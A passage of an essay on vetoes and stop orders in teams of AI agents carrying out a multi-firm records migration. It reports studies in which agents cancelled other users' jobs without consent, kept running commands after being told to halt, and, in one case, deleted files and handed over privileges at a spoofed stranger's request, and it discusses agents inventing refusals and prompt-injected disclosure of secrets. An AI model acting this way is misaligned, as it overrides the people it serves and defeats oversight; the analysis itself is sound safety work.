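| Send the email | Yes, as a text and a list of addresses | Yes | No |

The company can protect itself against a mailing firm that breaks its promise by leaving the email with a second firm. Erasing the old copy of the records is the difficult step. If the company had encrypted its records from the beginning and a neutral firm held the only key, that firm could make the old copy unreadable by destroying the key. But this works only if the old host has never had the key or an unencrypted copy, and a host that searches and sorts customer records usually needs to read them.

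A deposit from the old host can discourage cheating, but it must be large if cheating is hard to detect. Suppose a secret copy is worth $5,000 to the old host, and the company has a one in ten chance of discovering it. The deposit must then exceed $50,000, because the old host expects to lose only a tenth of it. Withholding the $2,000 payment until the old host signs a certificate would do little, since a host willing to keep the data would probably sign anyway. *(Im)possibility of Safe Exchange Mechanism Design*, a study of exchange between software agents, includes reputation among the possible mechanisms. A host with many customers may care more about its reputation than about any deposit the company could demand.

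When an AI agent takes part in a swap, ordinary software should hold its owner's secret and release it only after checking that every contract is in place with the right amount, recipient and deadline. A language model might disclose a secret in its context by mistake, or because a malicious message tricks it. If Alice reveals her secret before the others have locked their assets, Bob can take her coins and she may get nothing in return. The software can also claim the agent's assets before the deadline, even if the model is busy or offline.

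No ledger can show that the old host kept no copy of the data. The company can prove that the host certified the erasure, so its email to customers should say that, and not that the data are gone.

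## Who holds the veto, and when it lapses

An honest agent that refuses late can do as much damage as a dishonest one. Suppose the deletion agent votes yes in good faith but decides against the erasure after the new host has collected its fee. The company has paid and two firms hold the data, just as if the old host had planned to cheat. A veto is a refusal that the team's rules make binding on everyone, so the rules have to specify who holds one and when it lapses.

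### The latest moment for a veto

Take any joint action and suppose that four things are true of it:

- The first step to take effect is irreversible.
- The steps take effect at different moments.
- After the first step, a participant with a step still to do can refuse.
- Nobody else can do that participant's step.

Partial execution is then possible because the steps take effect at different moments. If the participant refuses after one step has happened but before its own, and nobody can replace it, its step will never happen and nobody can undo the first. A better protocol cannot prevent this, because the argument does not depend on any assumptions about messages or machines.

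To rule out partial execution, a team must make at least one of these statements false. It often can't choose whether a step is irreversible or when it takes effect, which leaves two options. Either every veto lapses before the first irreversible step, or someone else can do the step of any participant that may still refuse.

Whoever takes the first irreversible step can keep its veto slightly longer than the others. It may refuse until it acts, because nothing irreversible has happened before then. In the revised records move, this is the new host, which collects the fee.

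The revised move begins with a card hold, a scheduled erasure and a queued email because reversible first steps do no lasting harm. But if the notice agent might refuse to remove the email from the queue, the team should treat queuing it as irreversible.

Steps can take effect together when they are entries in one record. If the Cadillac, the bitcoin and Alice's coins were on the same ledger, a single transaction could move all three. A card processor, a storage system and a mail server share no such record. Scheduling all three steps for noon doesn't help, because one firm can still cancel at 11:59 while the others go ahead.

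A participant may still be able to refuse after it has lost the right to. A contract can end the old host's right to refuse at noon on Tuesday, but the old host can still refuse until it no longer controls the erasure. Deposits make a late refusal less likely but not impossible, which may be enough. If one move in 500 ends in a late refusal that costs $10,000, the average loss is $20 per move, and a company could reasonably accept that instead of paying for stronger protection.

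### When an agent learns something after its yes

Suppose the new host collects the fee on Tuesday. An hour later, the deletion agent discovers that the new host's copy is damaged, with a third of the records unreadable. Its veto has lapsed, but the erasure would destroy the only good copy. The rule keeps the action all-or-nothing, even though completing it is now the worst outcome.

One reply is to repeat the checks just before the first irreversible step. Suppose a serious new reason to refuse comes to light in 1% of moves per day. If four days pass between the vote and the payment, about 4% of moves will reach the payment with a problem that was unknown at the vote. If the agents check again ten minutes before the payment, only about one in 14,000 will. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports that a similar precaution helped teams of agents when the platform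 made each agent read its colleagues' messages before committing. A late check takes little effort, but it finds only what the agents look for, so in this case somebody would have had to test the new host's copy.

Another reply is that each participant should hand over the means to act when it votes, as the old host does when it schedules the erasure. This strengthens the guarantee but makes the objection worse, because the deletion agent can now see the loss coming and cannot prevent it. The old host could have its storage software erase the old copy only if the new host's copy passes a test. However, if that test can still fail after the payment, the veto has not lapsed, and the storage software now holds it. The team should run the same test before the payment and accept that a later failure will leave the fee paid and the old copy in place.

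A substitute is useful if the original agent refuses for a reason that matters only to its owner, such as a spending limit, but dangerous if the agent is right to object. Askell and colleagues point out that people who seize power illegitimately have always needed many others to cooperate, and that refusals by soldiers and officials have acted as a check. They want Claude to see itself as one of these "many hands". A team with an obedient substitute for every agent has removed that check, so substitutes are best kept for steps that could do little harm, such as sending an accurate email.

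The remaining reply is to accept partial execution when finishing would be worse. If the deletion agent refuses, the company has wasted its fee but still has all its records. Accepting that outcome is clearly right, and any rule that forbids it is too strict. But an agent that may refuse on serious grounds can invent them. The old host that wanted an extra $3,000 for the erasure could claim to have found damaged records and offer to look again for a price.

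The power to stop at this stage should therefore go to someone who gains nothing by using it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes a model from oil refineries. After a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, California required employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown because of a safety hazard, while the qualified operator in charge of the unit may order one. In the records move, any agent could report a problem after the payment, and a person all the firms had accepted beforehand would decide whether the erasure goes ahead.

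A team that adopts this arrangement can no longer guarantee that the remaining steps will always follow the payment, because somebody can still stop them to prevent a disaster. When a step would erase a company's only good copy, the ability to stop it matters more than the guarantee.

### The price of needing every vote

If each of ten agents refuses 5% of the time, independently of the others, the chance that all agree is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. The chance is 86% with three agents, 36% with 20 and 0.6% with 100. For ten agents to agree 95% of the time, each could refuse only about once in 200 requests. Asking again helps only if the refusals were random.

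*The Calculus of Consent* (Buchanan and Tullock, 1962) gives economists' standard account of how many members of a group should have to agree before the group acts. Each member faces two kinds of expected cost. External costs come from other people's decisions. According to the chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, they fall as more people have to agree, and reach zero when everyone must, since nobody would consent to an uncompensated loss. Decision costs are the time and bargaining needed to reach agreement, and they rise with the number who must agree. The best rule minimizes the sum of the two costs.

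*The Rule of Unanimity* concludes that a rational person would always want unanimity if reaching a decision took no time or effort. Letting one person decide for everyone takes the least time and effort, but *The Costs of Decision-Making* warns that this person's decisions may harm the others.

Mistaken refusals count against requiring unanimity, even though AI agents can exchange votes at almost no cost. Suppose each of ten agents wrongly objects to 5% of good actions and recognises half of the bad ones, again independently. One proposal in 20 is bad, stopping a good action costs $1,000, and letting a bad one through costs $10,000.

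| Objections needed to stop the action | Good actions stopped | Bad actions stopped | Average cost per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (any agent has a veto) | 40% | 99.9% | $382 |
| 2 | 9% | 98.9% | $87 |
| 3 | 1% | 94.5% | $38 |
| 6 (a majority) | Almost none | 38% | $312 |

With these numbers, requiring three objections is far cheaper than giving every agent a veto or deciding by majority. If a bad action cost $1 million instead, individual vetoes would be cheapest, at $430 per proposal compared with $619 for requiring two objections. The best rule therefore depends heavily on how much a bad action costs.

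The table applies only to agents acting as judges. As long as only the old host can erase its copy, the old host's agent can block the move before the vote, regardless of the rules.

### Teams made of copies of one model

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so their refusals are not independent. In the extreme case, ten copies with the same information always give the same answer. They stop only 5% of good actions instead of 40%, but also only half of the bad ones. Ten identical votes carry no more information than one, so the average cost is $298 however many objections the rule requires.

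*When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) tested something close to this by running the same agent repeatedly on multi-step tasks and taking the most common answer. This improved accuracy by at most two percentage points, compared with gains of five to 17 points in earlier work on questions answered in one go. An early wrong action leads the agent to the same wrong answer each time. Disagreement between runs was more useful as a warning that the answer was less trustworthy.

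Copies in a real team differ slightly because each receives different information. If one of ten copies refuses, it may have seen something the others have not, so the coordinator should look at its reason before dismissing the refusal as noise. A team could get more protection from the same number of votes by using different models or giving each copy a different part of the plan to examine.

### A test of mutual vetoes

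Variety among agents also has a drawback. In *Self-Evolving Coordination Protocol in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, De la Chica Rodriguez and Vera Díaz (2026) had six model-based judges assess six designs for a consensus protocol. Three judges used Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three used GPT-4, and each judge had its own speciality, such as efficiency, simplicity or the quality of the proofs. All six designs had already met the study's fixed requirements.

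| Rule | Designs accepted |
|---|---|
| Every judge has a veto | 0 of 6 |
| The average score must reach 0.6 | 6 of 6 |
| A rule the judges designed together | 2 of 6 |
| The same rule after one revision | 3 of 6 |

Under mutual veto, the judges blocked one another's preferences. They objected to efficient designs over their proofs, to designs with clear proofs over their overheads, and to new mechanisms over their complexity. Averaging removed the deadlock, but then no single objection, however serious, could stop a design.

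Under the rule the judges designed, an objection counts only if it identifies a specific fault that others can check. Such an objection blocks the design until the judge who raised it withdraws it or accepts an answer. The rule also rejects a design that is worse than another on every measure or far below one judge's favourite.

This was a single run, so it gives no reliable refusal rates. It included no bad designs, so it cannot show which rule is best at stopping them. The judges also had no steps to carry out themselves. Still, restricting the grounds for refusal seems worth copying. In the records move, the deletion agent could block the action by naming a damaged file, a legal order or a missing permission, but not by preferring a different hosting firm. The restriction would not help if the old host refused to act, but it would let the others see whether a refusal was legitimate.

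### Choosing the holder

Buchanan and Tullock's two costs also help in comparing possible holders of a veto:

| Who holds the veto | Cost of deciding | Who may still suffer from the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Every participant | High, since one refusal or missing vote ends the action | Outsiders, such as customers |
| The coordinator | Low | Participants whose objections it overlooks |
| A human overseer at the gate | A delay for each review | Anyone whose interests the overseer neglects |
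| A majority | Moderate | The outvoted minority |
| Those who would bear the harm | Very high if there are many | Participants who have paid to prepare |

Unanimity protects only those who have a vote, so it doesn't protect the customers. It also requires every agent to answer. Paliskara and colleagues compared one agent that served several users with teams in which each user had a separate agent. In one setting, researchers shared a budget for computing jobs. As teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that ever took an action fell from 66% to 10% for Claude Sonnet 5, and from 82% to 25% for GPT-5.6-sol. Nobody had asked these agents to vote, and a direct request might get more replies. But if agents in a large team were this passive about voting, a rule that treats silence as a no would abort almost every action.

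In this setting, the single agent achieved 64% of the best possible result with Claude Opus 5, compared with 30% for teams whose members could exchange messages. With Sonnet 5 the figures were 32% and 12%. Adding a team lead improved the results at every team size. These results favour giving the coordinator a large role when one organisation runs everything. But the single agent in the study had received every user's request, and no agent in the records move has that view of all three firms. If the company runs the coordinator, the other firms should let it stop the move but not let it overrule their refusals.

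The same experiment shows that agents may use a veto nobody meant to give them. Each agent had a tool that could cancel or shrink other users' jobs. GPT and Qwen agents did this without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59 times, and Opus 5 never did it. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because some of the cancelled jobs were worth less than the ones that replaced them. The exact figures deserve some caution because Sonnet 5, one of the models compared, also judged which cancellations lacked consent. Anyone with a cancel button holds a veto in practice, even if the contract doesn't grant one, so the software should disable each person's or agent's button when their veto lapses.

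A human overseer can examine the whole plan at the gate and notice a problem that no single agent sees. People often fail to use a veto, though. Perez cites an aviation study in which pilots broke off only about 3% of unstable landing approaches, although the rules required them to do so every time. Frequent requests make this worse. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, note that cookie banners have taught people to click without reading, and expect the same if agents ask for consent at every step. An overseer should therefore get one request per joint action, just before the first irreversible step, with drafts of all the steps attached.

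A majority vote is useful for settling facts, such as whether the new host's copy is complete, but the result depends on how the software counts the votes. *Ontology-Governed Epistemic Authorization in Heterogeneous LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) kept the agents' proposals the same and changed only the rule for combining them. Depending on the rule, the system wrongly authorised anywhere from none to six of 12 actions. In one case, it authorised an action because it treated an agent's "unknown" as a losing vote. If two agents say the copy is complete and the one that tried to open it says "unknown", the team should investigate before counting the votes. Majorities can also shift as agents revise their answers, as Ruan and colleagues point out, so the software has to set a deadline for changing votes.

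Some systems give nobody a veto. In Proxifield, a protocol by Tambwekar, Feng and colleagues (2026), an agent sends a planned action to selected other agents, who accept it, reject it or suggest another. If all accept, the agent acts. If any agent rejects the plan or fails to reply, the first agent reconsiders but may still go ahead. In a simulated sea rescue by drones, the protocol scored higher than central coordination, by 5.4% with five drones and by 59.5% with 50. At the highest rate of permanent drone failures, it kept 73.6% of its score, while central coordination kept 38.8%. These figures compare whole protocols, so they don't show how much the non-binding rejections contributed.

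Advice is enough for the drones because each rescue is valuable by itself. If one drone ignores good advice, the others can still save people. But an erasure made over another agent's objection may ruin the whole records move, so the objection has to be binding until the veto lapses.

The people who would bear the harm have the best claim to a veto and are often the hardest to ask. If the company has 10,000 customers and each independently has a one in 1,000 chance of objecting, the chance that nobody objects is about 0.005%. The company could appoint a representative for the customers, such as a privacy officer who does not answer to the team that wants the move. For matters that affect only one customer, it can let that customer opt out and still go ahead with the others.

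In the records move, each agent would keep a veto over its own step, and the privacy officer would have one on behalf of the customers. All these vetoes would lapse just before the new host collects the fee. After that, only the person the firms had chosen for emergencies could stop the erasure.

### When somebody withdraws consent

A customer may agree to the move and then change her mind. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a withdrawal may not reach every agent in a chain. One agent may keep acting as if the consent still held, and others may already have stored the person's data. Their account is informed opinion, based on a three-day workshop with 30 experts, rather than a measurement.

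Cancelling a transaction doesn't remove these traces. In one example, an agent gives a restaurant the user's address while trying to book a table. The booking fails and the agent tries another restaurant, but the first one still has the address.

Even an agent that receives the message may not respond properly. *When Users Change Their Mind* (2026) tested six models on web tasks in which the user added to, revised or withdrew a request partway through. The agents often kept following the old request, or failed to reconcile what they had already done with the new one.

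Suppose a customer tells the company on Tuesday morning that she does not want the new host to have her data. The new host has already loaded its copy, so it is too late to prevent the disclosure, but she can still prevent further use. If her message arrives before the payment, the company can have her record removed from the new host's copy and continue with everyone else's, because each customer's record is separate. If it arrives after the erasure, the new host holds the only copy, so the company has to ask whether she wants her record back before having the new host delete it.

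Her power to stop the whole move should lapse with the other vetoes, but she can keep the right to have her own data removed. The company can treat the withdrawal like a commit decision and keep sending it until every firm that holds her data has acknowledged it. The gate should also check the current list of withdrawals just before the release, rather than rely on the list from the time of the vote. Otherwise the mailing firm may send her a welcome message from a host she has rejected.

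### Orders to stop

An agent's owner or developer may also order it to stop, which is in effect another veto and usually does not expire. If each of the three firms can halt its agent at any time, any one of them can still cause partial execution after every agent has given up its right to refuse.

Askell and colleagues ask Claude to comply if Anthropic genuinely orders a pause, and to express any disagreement openly. They give two reasons. Stopping is rarely harmful, and the ability to stop a model is an important safety mechanism. Whether the first reason holds for the records move depends on the order of the steps:

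| When everything stops | Result |
|---|---|
| Before the payment | The company stays with the old host. |
| After the payment, before the erasure | Two firms hold the data. Somebody can erase the old copy later. |
| During the erasure | The old copy is damaged, but the new host has a complete one. |
| After the erasure, before the email | Customers write to the wrong firm until somebody sends the email. |
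| After the erasure, before the payment (in an unsafe order) | The company loses its records at the end of the week unless somebody pays. |

If the team takes the steps in the safe order, stopping at any point does limited harm as long as the new host's copy is good. A team that arranges its steps to survive a failure therefore also makes it safer to obey a command to stop.

In the last row, stopping is harmful and only the second reason supports compliance. That reason is still strong, because an agent with bad values or a mistaken view of the situation could also claim that it had to finish, and the person giving the order often couldn't tell whether the agent was right. So the payment agent should stop and report that the old copy is gone and the fee is due on Friday. A person then has days to make the payment or tell the agent to make it. If the harm would follow within seconds, nobody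 would have time to read the report, and software outside the model would have to bring the action to a safe state.

The law already recognises that some activities need a gradual stop. Perez gives the example of a chemical plant, where an abrupt halt can cause the explosion or gas release it was meant to prevent. When an American court halts a dangerous workplace operation, federal law lets the operator shut it down in a "safe and orderly manner". The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to halt high-risk systems "in a safe state", but Perez objects that it leaves open who may give the order and what counts as safe.

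Halting an agent also leaves its earlier instructions in force. If the old host stops its deletion agent after the agent has scheduled the erasure, the storage software will still carry it out. Scheduling the erasure ensures that it happens even if the agent crashes or changes its mind, so an order that reaches only the agent can't prevent it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) therefore also makes whoever controls the environment in which an agent acts responsible for reversing the agent's effects when necessary. None of the three firms controls all three environments, so each needs to know which of its queues and scheduled jobs an order to stop must reach.

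Agents may also obey the wrong person. Perez reports that an agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The software that receives a stop order should verify the sender before passing it on.

### Whether agents stop when told

*Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* (Munirathinam, 2026) tested what agents do when they are told to halt in the middle of a job. The agent had to check a server's disk space, memory, load and busiest programs, then write a summary. After its first or second command, it received a notice that the operator had halted the operation and that it should issue no further commands.

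GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini never stopped in 40 runs. They ran about 2.5 more commands on average, roughly the rest of the job. In half of the runs, the notice appeared at the end of a command's output, and the agents never mentioned it. In the other half, it arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time, but only after finishing.

Other models behaved differently with the notice in the command output. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 16 of 20 runs, and GPT-4o-mini again stopped in none. In a further test with simulated tools, six models stopped in 28 of 120 runs (23%). Gemini stopped in all 20 of its runs, while each of the other five models, including Claude Sonnet 5, stopped in five or fewer of its 20. When ordinary software watched for the notice and ended the agent's run, all 120 runs stopped, which follows from the design because the model has no chance to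 continue. None of 60 runs without a notice stopped by mistake.

Ignoring a notice in a command's output can be reasonable. Claude, for example, is meant to treat instructions in tool results only as information. The runs with a message in the conversation are more worrying, but they covered only two older models. The server check also made no changes, so the agents may have seen little harm in finishing it.

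The study also gives some support to early vetoes. When a server asked agents not to begin, four leading models withdrew in 66 of 80 runs (82.5%). Agents seem more willing to leave a job alone than to abandon one they have started, though the comparison with the later halts is rough because the tasks differed.

Software that stops an agent instantly will do so even between the erasure and the payment. Munirathinam's proposed standard for halts therefore allows an agent to take "only the minimal step needed to leave a safe state". *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a safety test for agents, is stricter: it counts a run as unsafe if the agent carries out any queued action after an order to stop, and allows only actions such as pausing, cancelling, saving its progress and reporting. An agent that paid the fee to save the records after such an order would fail the test.

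The strict rule is easier to enforce and harder to abuse, because under the more permissive rule an agent that wants to finish can describe almost any step as necessary for safety. The permissive rule handles a half-finished job better. A team can get most of the benefit of both by deciding before the vote what should happen if an order to stop arrives at each stage. For an unsafe sequence of steps, the team might decide that if the order arrives after the old copy is gone, the company's software pays the fee and does nothing else. The model then stops immediately and does not have to judge which step is minimal.
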